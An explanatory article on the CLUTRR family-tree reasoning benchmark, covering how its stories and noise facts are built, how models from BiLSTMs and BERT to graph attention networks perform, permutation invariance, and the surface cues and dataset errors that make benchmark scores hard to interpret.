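# How input order, added noise and gender words change the answers of neural reasoning models

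## The task, the models and the kinds of noise

Relational reasoning is the inference of unstated relations from stated ones. Machine-learning researchers often study it with family trees, because the rules are familiar and a program can generate any number of families. For example, if Donald's father is Michael and Michael's sister is Dorothy, then Dorothy is Donald's aunt. This is true whichever fact comes first, and even if the story also mentions Dorothy's dentist. But a neural network that takes in the facts as a string of words can change its answer when the facts are reordered or irrelevant ones are added. It can also get the right answer without using the chain of relations, because a word like "her" narrowed down the possibilities.

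The entities in this story are Donald, Michael and Dorothy. A fact is one stated relation between two entities, written as a triple. The story has two facts: (Donald, father, Michael), read "Donald's father is Michael", and (Michael, sister, Dorothy). The query is the ordered pair (Donald, Dorothy), which means "What is Dorothy to Donald?" Composing the relations gives the answer: "father" followed by "sister" is "aunt", a relation that links Donald directly to Dorothy, without Michael. For the reversed pair, (Dorothy, Donald), the answer is "nephew". The answer requires two facts, so the story's clause length, k, is 2. The facts together make up the relational input, and the order in which they are listed doesn't affect their meaning.

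*Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories Assessing Systematic Generalisation in Neural Models* (Li and Minervini, 2022) gives the original English story, in which "Dorothy's brother Michael and her" go out for ice cream, and Michael is Donald's proud father. The sentences run in the opposite direction to the chain from Donald to Dorothy and never use the word "sister". A reader has to reverse "brother" and know Dorothy's gender to work out that she is Michael's sister.

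### How CLUTRR builds a story

The story comes from *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark whose name is short for Compositional Language Understanding and Text-based Relational Reasoning. It generates short stories about invented families, each with a query about two people whose relation the story does not state. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, call it the most popular benchmark for systematic reasoning, the ability to apply learned rules in new combinations.

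The generator starts with a random family. It samples people with genders, marries some of them and gives them children, within limits that the experimenter sets. Then it applies its rules over and over until the family graph also holds the grandparents, uncles, nieces and so on. The paper's appendix lists sixteen rules, all of one shape, in which two relations end to end give a third:

r₁(X, Z) and r₂(Z, Y) imply r(X, Y)

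For Donald, r₁ is "parent", r₂ is "sibling" and r is "uncle or aunt".

Next the generator picks a target relation at random from the graph, here (Donald, aunt, Dorothy), and applies backward chaining, which replaces a conclusion with premises that imply it. The target splits into two facts, that Michael is Donald's parent and that Dorothy is Michael's sibling, which is enough for k = 2. For k = 3 the generator picks one of these facts at random and splits it again with any rule that fits. For example, it might replace the sibling fact with the facts that Ruth is Michael's mother and Dorothy is Ruth's daughter. Backward chaining in a logic program normally stops at the first proof, but this version continues until it has split the target into k facts.

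To turn the symbolic facts into English, Sinha and colleagues showed sets of one, two or three facts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers were told to write a short story around each set without giving away the implied relation, and the benchmark keeps the 79% of stories that every reviewer approved. The collection has 6,016 paraphrases, about 19 for each possible combination of relations. To make longer stories, the generator joins paraphrases and fills in new names. In one of the paper's examples, Frank goes to the park with his father Brett and phones his brother Boyd about a beer, after which Boyd is at a baseball game with his son Jim. The question is how Jim is related to Brett. The plot makes little sense, but the family relations are consistent, and Jim is Brett's grandson.

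Names come from a list of 300 common English first names. In their own experiments, Sinha and colleagues replaced every name with a placeholder such as @entity-7, drawn at random for each story from a fixed pool. This stops a model from learning anything about a particular name. It also removes the gender cue in a name like Dorothy, so in the opening story only the pronoun "her" still shows that Dorothy is female.

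The model answers with one of 22 kinship words, which form eleven male-female pairs:

- father and mother, son and daughter, brother and sister, husband and wife
- grandfather and grandmother, grandson and granddaughter, uncle and aunt, nephew and niece
- father-in-law and mother-in-law, son-in-law and daughter-in-law, brother-in-law and sister-in-law

The rules are gender-neutral. They give "uncle or aunt", and the gender of the second person in the query determines which is correct. A model that composes the relations perfectly but mistakes Dorothy's gender therefore scores zero on the story, while one that identifies only her gender still narrows the options from 22 to 11. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) points out that *CLUTRR* cannot be solved without gender, so using gender words is not in itself evidence against a model.

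Sources differ slightly on the number of labels. The *Dataset Card for CLUTRR* lists 21 for the released files, leaving out brother-in-law, and *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) counts 20 relations in the stories.

The data also contain mistakes. Some come from the rules, which simplify real families. For example, one rule treats the grandparent of a person's child as that person's parent, though the grandparent could also be a parent-in-law. *Attention at Absolute Zero* identifies nine short test stories for which the benchmark's rules derive two different relations. Other mistakes come from the noise. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* traces 16 wrong predictions, in a sample of 400 stories from a corrected version of the generator, to errors in the data. In one of these stories, Bruno is labeled as Maryann's uncle, but an added sentence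 describes him as her son. A gap of a few percentage points between two models on CLUTRR is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

A more basic limit comes from the rules, each of which merges two neighbouring relations. Das and colleagues observe that every CLUTRR problem therefore reduces to finding a path between the two people and shortening it step by step. Many ordinary inferences do not work this way. In their example, the proof that Ann is Todd's maternal aunt has to go through Wes, who lies on no path between Ann and Todd. A model's results on CLUTRR are therefore evidence of how it reasons along chains, and only indirect evidence of how it reasons about relations in general.

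### Three kinds of noise

A clean story contains only the facts needed to find the answer. CLUTRR can also add noise facts, which are true of the family but not needed for the answer. The needed facts form a path through the family graph, from Donald through Michael to Dorothy. Sinha and colleagues classify noise by where the path formed by the added facts meets this path.

| Noise | Where the added path attaches | Sentence added to the opening story | Effect on the graph |
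|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Both ends lie on the chain | "Michael and Dorothy visited their mother, Ruth." | Closes a loop |
| Irrelevant | One end lies on the chain | "Dorothy took her son Paul to the dentist." | Adds a dead-end branch |
| Disconnected | Neither end lies on the chain | "Helen bought her brother George a bicycle." | Adds a separate island |

The name "supporting" can mislead, because the answer does not depend on these facts. They are called that because they add a second, longer route: Donald's father is Michael, Michael's mother is Ruth, and Ruth's daughter is Dorothy. An irrelevant fact branches off the chain and never rejoins it; *Introducing CLUTRR*, the developers' plain-language account, describes it as a dangling path. A disconnected fact is about people who have no stated link to anyone in the query.

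None of the three sentences changes how Dorothy is related to Donald. But the one about the dentist contains a second "her" that refers to Dorothy, which helps in choosing between "uncle" and "aunt", though not in working out the relation itself. Only noise that touches the chain can carry this kind of information about the people in the query.

The benchmark has four datasets for noise experiments, one for each kind of training story: clean, supporting, irrelevant and disconnected. Each has about 10,000 stories for training and validation, with k of 2 or 3, and test stories of all four kinds. Sinha and colleagues held back 20% of the paraphrases and 10% of the possible combinations of relations during training, so the test stories use unfamiliar wording and some unfamiliar chains. Two more datasets, both noise-free, test whether models trained on chains of up to three or four facts can handle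 chains of up to ten.

Two details of the released files can lead to faulty comparisons. For a model trained on clean stories, the dataset card lists clean test stories at k = 2 and k = 3 but noisy ones only at k = 3, although the paper gives both lengths throughout. The card also swaps two task numbers. In the official code, documented under the title *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoniong*, task 2 is supporting noise and task 3 is irrelevant noise.

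### The models

The small models that Sinha and colleagues trained differ in their encoder, the part that turns the story into a vector (a list of numbers). Each model then joins this vector to the vectors of the two query entities, and a two-layer network converts the result into a probability for each kinship word.

Most of the encoders are sequence models, which read their input item by item or with information about position. The simplest is the BiLSTM, a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM goes through the text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, and the bidirectional version makes a second pass from the end. One variant averages the summaries over all the words, and another weights them by learned attention. A Relation Network uses an LSTM on each sentence separately and then applies a small network to every pair of sentences. MAC, which had done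 well on questions about pictures, makes six passes over the story in these experiments. On each pass, the query entities help determine which words contribute to an updated memory.

BERT is a transformer, a network in which attention connects every word directly with every other and position information supplies the word order. For the family stories, Sinha and colleagues froze the weights BERT had already learned from a large body of text and trained only the layers on top, which in the BERT-LSTM variant include an LSTM. Poor scores for BERT in this setting would therefore be stronger evidence about the limits of its frozen representations than about those of a fully retrained transformer.

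The graph attention network (GAT) is a graph model that receives the entities as nodes and the facts as edges labelled with relations. In each round, every node gathers messages from its neighbours, weights them by attention and updates its own vector. The model used here runs three rounds, so information can travel across three facts. The gathering step is a kind of sum, so the order of the facts doesn't affect the result. The GAT also receives the correct graph as input, so it doesn't have to extract the facts from English text. When it outperforms a BiLSTM, either advantage could be the cause.

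Li and Minervini's experiments help separate the two. They wrote out each of the same graphs as a list of triples, called a linearised graph, so that a recurrent network such as an LSTM or the simpler GRU could read it. For example, two triples become "Donald, father, Michael, Michael, sister, Dorothy". Like the GAT, these models don't have to process English text, but they do read their input in a particular order. In a clean story the triples follow the path, which is the most convenient order possible.

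One more difference separates Li and Minervini's two families. Their recurrent models compute

ŷ = softmax(W[emb(F) ‖ emb(Q)])

where F is the list of facts, Q the query, emb an encoder, ‖ the joining of two vectors, W a matrix of learned weights and ŷ the resulting probabilities. The network encodes the facts without knowing which two people the query concerns. Their graph models have emb(Q | F) in place of emb(Q), which means that they take the vectors of the two queried people from the graph after the messages have passed. So a contrast between the families is not purely a contrast between order and no order.

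Unlike all of these, large language models have been trained on text that uses words like "aunt" many times, whereas a BiLSTM must learn from a few thousand stories that a parent's sister is an aunt. Experimenters usually give large language models the facts in a prompt without further training. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, for instance, gives current Qwen and Gemma models short statements that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is a parent of Eric, and asks what Julia is to Eric. The prompt states each person's gender, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a pronoun. Other experiments use CLUTRR itself. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) takes 3,073 of its stories, asks for step-by-step reasoning and restricts the final answer to 21 kinship words. Unneeded statements in such prompts are called distractors, and they need not be about families.

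### Order, noise and surface cues

To test for order sensitivity, an experimenter gives a model the same facts in two different orders and checks whether its answer changes. Average accuracy can miss such changes, because a model that solves 70 problems out of 100 in either order may solve a different 70 each time. CLUTRR has settings for chain length and noise but none that reshuffles a given story, so most of the direct evidence on order has to come from other tests.

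Testing whether noise matters requires a different comparison, between a problem and the same problem with something added. The cause of a change in accuracy is harder to identify here, because an extra sentence makes the text longer, can separate the needed facts and may introduce new gender words. A drop in accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the model followed the wrong path. A rise would also need explaining, since the added facts contribute nothing to the inference.

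A surface cue is a feature of the wording that helps a model predict the answer without making the inference. The cue is spurious when the model uses it in place of the inference. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this, so the experimenter has to vary the cue and the relation separately. In the opening story, changing "her" to "him" changes the correct answer from "aunt" to "uncle". If "her" stays but Michael becomes the brother of Donald, the correct answer changes from "aunt" to "sister". A model that composes relations gets both changes right, while one that relies on the pronoun gets the first right but may well still answer "aunt" to the second.

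## What theory says about order and shortcuts

A model that works out family relations correctly gives the same answer however the facts are listed. The mathematical name for this property is permutation invariance. A function f is permutation-invariant if

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

for every permutation π, meaning every rearrangement of the positions 1 to n. Here each x is a fact, and f is everything the model does between reading the facts and answering a fixed query. The opening story has two facts, so there is only one equation to check: the answer must stay the same when "Donald's father is Michael" and "Michael's sister is Dorothy" change places.

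Invariance doesn't imply correctness. A model that answers "aunt" to every question is perfectly invariant.

### Sums and running summaries

Addition is the simplest way to get invariance, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that it is also fully general. If the elements come from a countable collection, as facts about a finite list of names and relations do, then every permutation-invariant function of a set X has the form

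f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x))

The function φ turns each element into numbers on its own, the sum merges them, and ρ computes the answer from the total.

Each node in a graph model likewise combines its neighbours' messages by a sum or, as Li and Minervini note, by a mean or maximum. None of these operations depends on the order of the messages. Michael's node has two neighbours, Donald and Dorothy, and it receives the same two messages whichever fact comes first. This is true for any weights, so even an untrained model is invariant to the order of the facts.

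An LSTM has no such step. It updates a state s with each new item, so after two facts the state is f(f(s₀, x₁), x₂), and after a swap it is f(f(s₀, x₂), x₁). Nothing in the architecture makes these equal, though particular weights can. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and Globerson (2020), in *Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models*, give the example of a recurrent network whose state is the largest number so far, which is the same in any order. They also prove that a network trained on data is invariant if it passes a simple test:

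f(s, x₁, x₂) = f(s, x₂, x₁)

for every state s that the network can reach and every pair of inputs. Swapping neighbours is enough because any rearrangement is a series of such swaps. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network passes, so they add the average squared difference between the two sides to the training loss, as a penalty. On images of handwritten digits with nearby pixels scrambled, the penalty raised a GRU's accuracy from 83.3% to 97.7%.

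It is less clear whether built-in invariance makes a model better at the task itself. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up to ten digits and tested them on as many as 100. Their sum-based network did much better than an LSTM or a GRU. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, found the experiment "a bit suspicious", since a network with a built-in sum has little left to learn. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues used sequences of similar lengths, but the task was to tell whether the number of ones was odd or even, and the recurrent network did better. Each design did well where its basic operation suited the task. Family stories require a different operation, composing relations.

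### Composing relations in reading order

Composition depends on order:

- father, then sister = aunt
- sister, then father = father

A father's sister is an aunt, while a sister's father is one's own father. CLUTRR's rules include both compositions in gender-neutral form.

Suppose a network ignores the names and merges each relation it reads into a running answer. Given "Donald, father, Michael, Michael, sister, Dorothy", its answer goes from "father" to "aunt", which is correct. If the two facts are swapped, its answer goes from "sister" to "father". Correcting for Dorothy's gender would only change this to "mother", so the network fails the swap test on the first pair of facts.

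Using the names would have prevented the error. They show that the sister fact starts at Michael, so a network that used them could hold this fact in memory until another fact linked Donald to Michael. With chain-ordered data, a network never needs to do this, because each fact starts where the last one ended.

On such data, composing in reading order works well, and it can work for chains far longer than those in training. Li and Minervini's results fit this. They trained models on clean stories of two to four facts, with the triples in chain order. On stories of ten facts, their GRU was still right 92% of the time, against 62% for the best graph model. They also call the sequence models' sensitivity to order a "fatal flaw". We can't tell from the 92% alone whether the GRU ignored names, since a network that tracked them would do just as well on a chain-ordered test.

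A noise fact can mislead the same network without any shuffling. If "Dorothy's husband is Carl" is added to the end of the story, the running answer goes from "father" to "aunt" to "uncle", because an aunt's husband is an uncle. The query is still about Dorothy, but the answer describes Carl. CLUTRR's rules don't include this last composition, so a network trained only on its stories might produce some other word. Trained sequence models often fail on noisy stories, but updating the answer with a noise fact is only one possible reason.

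Noise can affect graph models too. Carl's node sends an extra message to Dorothy's node, which changes the sum. Permutation invariance only covers reordering the same facts, so a model has to learn separately which facts to ignore.

The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of facts. Two facts have two orders, four have 24 and ten have 10! = 3,628,800. Chain-ordered training uses only one of them, so failing on all the others does not change a network's training loss.

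### Sorting the facts in a transformer

A model could handle shuffled facts by sorting them first and then combining them. In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) ask whether a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most large language models, can do the sorting. In their simplified task, the model receives the shuffled sequence and an exact description of the shuffle, and only has to restore the original sequence.

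Alur and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with a causal mask cannot undo a shuffle of its input, however many layers it has. The mask lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions, but undoing a shuffle requires moving at least one item from a later position to an earlier one. Without the mask, two layers are enough. Two layers are also enough with the mask if blank "scratch" tokens follow the input, because the model can write the sorted sequence there. Alur and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why language models benefit from writing out intermediate steps.

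The theorem is limited evidence about family stories. It applies to a simplified model that lacks the feed-forward layers of a real transformer. More importantly, a model doesn't have to sort the facts to answer the question. The last position can draw on every fact, so a transformer could in principle follow the names from there. The theorem rules out one way to achieve order invariance but not others, such as building it into the design of a language model.

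### Statistical features that predict the answer

Models can exploit other regularities besides reading order. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that reasoning problems inevitably contain many of them. They define a statistical feature as a statistic of a problem that correlates strongly with the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues used small logic puzzles. Each has some given statements ("Alice is smart"), some rules ("If smart, evil") and a query ("Alice is evil"), which is true if it follows from the statements and rules and false otherwise. BERT can solve these puzzles. When Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that nearly every layer performed one step of inference, it solved every puzzle of up to ten steps.

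Training BERT on examples gave a different result. The researchers generated puzzles in two ways. The first method chose rules at random and computed what follows from them, while the second chose what should be true and then found rules to match. Both methods can produce every possible puzzle. BERT trained on puzzles from the first method solved 95.5% of six-step puzzles from that method but only 57.3% of those from the second, where guessing gives about 50%. After training on a mixture of both kinds, BERT solved 95.6% of six-step puzzles from the mixture but only 55.2% of those from a slightly altered version of the second method.

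The number of rules is part of the explanation. In this kind of logic, adding a rule can make new conclusions provable but never makes an old one unprovable. Queries therefore tend to be true more often when a puzzle has more rules, unless the dataset is designed to prevent this. In randomly generated puzzles with 80 rules, 92.7% of the queries were true, so a model can do well on randomly generated puzzles by counting rules.

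For puzzles with up to 80 rules, Zhang and colleagues removed this feature by discarding puzzles until the rule count no longer predicted the answer. They had to generate 5.6 million puzzles to keep 560,000. When BERT trained on the original data was tested on six-step puzzles from the balanced set, its accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 88.3%, which is good evidence that it had used the rule count. Training on balanced data raised accuracy on the second kind of puzzle from 57.3% to 68.1%, which is still far from reliable reasoning.

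Removing several features together requires many more puzzles. If 97.5% of the puzzles in a group are true, the researchers balance it by keeping the 2.5% that are false and an equal number of true ones. This leaves 5% of the group, so they must start with 20 times as many puzzles as they want to keep. The figures below are for one group of puzzles as the researchers fix more of its features. The branching factor is the average number of conditions per rule, counting each given statement as a rule with one condition.

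| Features held fixed | Share of queries that are true | Puzzles needed for each one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 given statements | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| The same, with a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 |
| The same, with 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

There are countless such features, and some are too complicated for anyone to think of, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing them all is infeasible.

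CLUTRR also has features of this kind. If the last fact of a clean two-fact story is "sister", CLUTRR's rules allow only four of the 22 answers: sister, daughter, granddaughter and aunt. A model can learn this without using the first fact.

The argument is convincing for randomly generated data, but it doesn't show that neural networks can never learn to reason. It evaluates only one remedy, discarding examples. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) adds examples that weaken the correlations, and *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) has the model learn the next step of the proof rather than only "true" or "false". In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), transformers trained on suitable examples learned to follow a chain link by link and solved every test problem, including ones more complex than any in training.

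Correlations can also be legitimate. *Competency Problems* (2021) proposes treating every correlation between a single feature and the answer as spurious. By that standard the word "her" in Dorothy's story is spurious, although the choice between "aunt" and "uncle" properly depends on it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a feature can correlate with the answer even if changing the feature would not change the answer, and that a feature that does affect the answer can be uncorrelated with it. Deciding which correlations are harmful therefore takes knowledge of the subject.

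### Which shortcut a trained model uses

None of these arguments can show which method a particular trained model has learned. A network that composes in reading order and one that follows the names can score identically on chain-ordered stories. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general problem that many predictors can perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, and the usual procedure doesn't distinguish between them.

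Tests outside that distribution can check the reading-order hypothesis because it predicts particular mistakes, such as "father" or "mother" for Donald's story with its facts swapped. If a model makes these mistakes consistently, that supports the hypothesis. If it gives some other wrong answer, the model is sensitive to order for a different reason.

### Measuring order sensitivity

Suppose a model answers four questions, each with its facts in three orders. Order A is the chain order.

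| Correct answer | Order A | Order B | Order C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | aunt | aunt | aunt |
| Nephew | nephew | nephew | son |
| Grandmother | grandmother | mother | grandmother |
| Uncle | brother | brother | uncle |
| Accuracy | 75% | 50% | 75% |

Three measures summarise the effect of order:

- The mean accuracy drop is the accuracy in the original order minus the average accuracy in the others: 75% − 62.5% = 12.5 percentage points.
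- The flip rate is the share of pairs of orders that give different answers to the same question. The last three questions each have two such pairs out of three, so the rate is 6 out of 12, or 50%.
- The worst-order accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right in every order. Only the first qualifies, which gives 25%.

Orders A and C have the same accuracy, but half the answers differ between them, and the mean drop in accuracy doesn't show this. A low flip rate can also be misleading, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every order.

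Definitions vary between papers. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) shuffles the options in multiple-choice questions and defines the accuracy drop as average accuracy over all orders minus worst-order accuracy. In the example, that is 66.7% − 25%, or about 42 points instead of 12.5. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) counts a question as flipped if any two of its orders give different answers, which gives a flip rate of 75%.

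Ten facts can be arranged in too many orders to test them all, and a sample of orders misses some failures. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that, for questions with twelve options, testing two random orders exposed only 48% of the unstable answers, while testing four exposed 82%. Worst-order accuracy measured on a sample is therefore an upper limit on the true worst-order accuracy. The any-disagreement rate that Paruchuri and colleagues use cannot fall as orders are added, so rates measured with different numbers of orders are not directly comparable.

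Language models can give different answers to identical prompts, so to isolate the effect of order, Paruchuri and colleagues also ran the same order six times and subtracted the resulting flip rate. They also removed questions in which order carried meaning. In one set of image questions this excluded 52 of 70, because the question or its options referred to an image by its position. Shuffling the sentences of an English story can also change who a word like "his" refers to, a problem that facts written as triples don't have.

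## Models trained on clean stories and tested with noise

A model trained only on clean stories has never had to ignore a fact. Testing it on noisy stories can suggest what method it has learned. Added facts should not affect its answer if it follows the chain of facts linking the two people in the question, but they may well do so if it uses everything in the story.

Sinha and colleagues trained each of their models on clean stories with k of 2 or 3 and tested it on 100 stories per value of k. They ran the experiment ten times with newly generated stories. These are the average accuracies after clean training, where guessing among 22 kinship words would give about 0.05:

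| Model | Input | Clean | Supporting | Irrelevant | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with attention | Text | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| BiLSTM with averaging | Text | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Relation Network | Text | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| MAC | Text | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| BERT | Text | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| BERT-LSTM | Text | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
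| GAT | Graph | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Some of these averages come from runs with very different scores. The GAT's average of 0.24, for example, has a spread of ±0.20. The paper calls the spreads standard errors, but they are probably standard deviations, because ten scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.24 can't have a standard error above about 0.14.

### Why text models improved

The four text models without BERT scored higher when the added facts were connected to the chain. The BiLSTM with attention scored 0.58 on clean stories, 0.76 with supporting facts, 0.70 with irrelevant ones and 0.49 with disconnected ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models benefited from clues to people's genders in the extra sentences (examined in a later section).

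The low scores on clean stories leave plenty of room for such a gain. These low scores seem to come mainly from unfamiliar wording, because the text models nearly matched the GAT on clean stories when Sinha and colleagues used the same small set of paraphrases for training and testing. Clean stories were also fairly hard for crowd workers with limited time, who got 85% right at k = 2 and 77% at k = 3, while trained annotators with unlimited time got all of them right. The study did not test people on the noisy stories.

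The noisy test stories might also have been easier. Li and Minervini reran the text models on the released files, which allow every comparison to be made at k = 3. The BiLSTM with attention scored 0.41 on clean stories, 0.61 with supporting facts, 0.50 with irrelevant ones and 0.45 with disconnected ones. MAC rose from 0.58 on clean stories to between 0.61 and 0.65 on noisy ones. But the BiLSTM with averaging fell from 0.36 to 0.32 with supporting facts, so the gain is less consistent than in the 2019 figures.

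*Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* describes a system that is a useful control because it isn't trained on the stories and so can't learn shortcuts from them. The language model GPT-3 translates each story into facts, and a logic program then applies fixed kinship rules to those facts. On the original test stories for models trained on clean stories, the system scored 68% on clean stories, 62% on stories with supporting facts, 71% with irrelevant facts and 59% with disconnected facts.

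A difference of about ten points between two kinds of test story is therefore weak evidence about a model's reasoning. But the supporting stories were, if anything, slightly harder for this system, so easier stories are unlikely to explain the BiLSTM's 18-point rise. In the same comparison, GSM, a generative-symbolic model trained on clean text, scored 69% on clean stories, 66% with supporting facts, 77% with irrelevant facts and 36% with disconnected facts.

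### Why the graph model got worse

The GAT solved every clean story, but its accuracy fell to 0.24 when supporting facts were added. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to loops. Every clean training graph is a single line, with the two queried people at its ends. When a supporting fact adds a second route through Ruth, who is Michael's mother, it creates a loop, and Dorothy has two neighbours instead of one. The model never had to combine two routes or choose between them during training.

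Irrelevant facts also give someone on the chain an extra neighbour, but they create no loop. Accuracy still fell to 0.51, which suggests that loops explain only part of the loss in accuracy.

The paper's text says that disconnected facts caused no drop, but its table shows a fall from 1.00 to 0.80. Messages can't cross from one separate part of a graph to another, so Helen and her brother George can't affect Donald's or Dorothy's vector. They may still affect the answer, because the model also uses a vector for the story as a whole. That would explain the drop, though the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

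### Sequence models that scored zero

Li and Minervini tested their sequence and graph models on the same four kinds of story. They label their result columns using the numbering in *Compositional Language Understanding with Text-based Relational Reasoning*. The first digit is the kind of story (1 for clean, 2 for supporting, 3 for irrelevant and 4 for disconnected) and the second is k, the number of facts needed. For example, "2.3" means stories with supporting noise that need three facts.

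The recurrent models had been the best on long clean chains. The GRU's 92% at ten facts was no exception, as a simple recurrent network (RNN) reached 91% and the LSTM 87%. With noise, the ranking reversed:

| Model | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, LSTM and GRU (each) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multi-head attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bag of embeddings | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
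| Convolutional network | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| GAT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Attention-based graph network (AGNN) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Graph convolutional network (GCN) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Relational GCN | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple GCN | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The RNN, LSTM and GRU got every clean story right and every noisy story wrong, in every run. This is worse than random guessing among 22 words, which would have about a 1% chance of missing all of 100 independent stories and a much smaller chance of doing so repeatedly. The networks probably applied a consistent rule that works on clean stories and fails on noisy ones.

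Length alone probably doesn't make the rule fail. A three-fact story with one noise fact added has four facts in total, and in the chain-length experiment, an LSTM and a GRU trained on stories with two and three facts both scored 97% on clean four-fact stories.

A more plausible explanation is that the networks learned to ignore the query. In a clean story, the query is always about the people at the two ends of the chain, so a network that composes relations in reading order never needs to check who the query is about. Adding a noise fact, such as the one about Dorothy's husband, Carl, leads that network to describe the wrong person. Accuracy figures alone can't confirm this explanation.

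The size of the test set complicates these results. On clean stories with k = 2, the convolutional network averaged 0.20 with a spread of 0.2582, which is exactly what ten runs give if four score 0.5 and six score 0. The bag-of-embeddings model scored 0.5 in every run. For models that don't read the English text, the k = 2 set therefore seems to contain only two different problems, repeated many times.

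The noisy sets seem more varied, because scores on them take many intermediate values, but they too may contain few distinct chains. Even so, guessing is still unlikely to explain the zeros. If each noisy set had only ten different chains, a random guesser would have about a one-in-a-million chance of missing all of them in all three sets and all ten runs.

### Is this order sensitivity?

Li and Minervini conclude that their sequence models are "very sensitive to the order of sequences". One of their two evaluations lengthens the chain and the other adds noise, but neither tests this conclusion directly by presenting the same facts in a different order.

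The bag-of-embeddings model also scored zero with supporting noise, even though it adds up the vectors of its input and so can't be affected by their order. A score of zero therefore doesn't require order sensitivity, although this model is not a close match for the LSTM because it solved only half of the clean stories.

The position of the noise facts also matters, but Li and Minervini don't specify where a noise triple goes in the list. A noise triple at the end, as in Carl's case, could overwrite a correct answer, while one in the middle would separate two facts that the network needs to combine. If the position varied from story to story, a network that combines facts from left to right would make several kinds of mistake.

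A direct test would be to give a trained network each clean three-fact story in all six orders. If accuracy stayed at 1.00, the zeros would have to come from the extra facts. If accuracy fell sharply, changing the order would be enough on its own to make the network fail.

### Conflicting results for the graph attention network

With supporting noise, the GAT scored 0.24 in the 2019 experiments and 0.99 in Li and Minervini's. Each figure is an average over several runs, so the difference is too large to be luck.

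One possible cause is the rule for choosing the final model. Training produces many versions of a network, and the experimenter keeps the one that does best on a separate set of validation stories. Li and Minervini report results for two rules. One keeps the version with the highest validation accuracy, and the other keeps the version with the lowest validation loss, which also takes account of how confident the model is. The 0.99 comes from the accuracy rule. Under the loss rule, the spread between runs was 0.22 instead of 0.02. Ten scores with a spread that large can't average more than about 0.95, and at least some of those runs must have done much worse.

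This instability makes sense, because the validation stories are clean and can't show which of two equally accurate versions will handle a loop. But the choice of rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With supporting noise, the AGNN averaged 0.85 under the loss rule and 0.86 under the accuracy rule, while the simple GCN averaged 0.34 and 0.36.

The networks also differed in size. Sinha and colleagues chose their settings on the chain-length task and used vectors of 100 numbers for people and 20 for relations. Li and Minervini searched for settings again on the noise dataset and chose 500 and 100. Larger vectors may have made it easier to keep two routes separate, but neither experiment varied only the size.

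Finally, Sinha and colleagues generated new test stories for each run, while Li and Minervini used one released set. If that set contains only a few distinct chains, the GAT could have scored 0.99 by handling a few particular loops well. Running both versions of the GAT on both kinds of test set would separate these explanations.

The other graph models' results support the original explanation better than the GAT's do. All four did worst on supporting noise, and the relational GCN and simple GCN failed on little else. This is good evidence that graph models trained only on lines have difficulty with loops, but neither 0.24 nor 0.99 is a reliable estimate for the GAT.

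### Ambiguous and faulty stories

Some CLUTRR stories have more than one valid answer. In one sample story from Sinha and colleagues, Christopher is Charles's son and Randolph's nephew, and the correct label for Randolph's relation to Charles is "brother". But Randolph could also be the brother of Christopher's mother, which would make him Charles's brother-in-law. A supporting fact, such as Randolph and Charles having the same mother, could show which answer is right. Such a fact is useful here even though it is classed as unneeded, but a trained model may already have learned that the usual CLUTRR answer is "brother".

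Other labels are wrong. In another printed sample, Celina is the mother of Bethany, Bethany is the mother of Jackie, and Jackie's sister Fran is Thomas's daughter. Celina must be Thomas's mother or mother-in-law, but she is labeled as his daughter.

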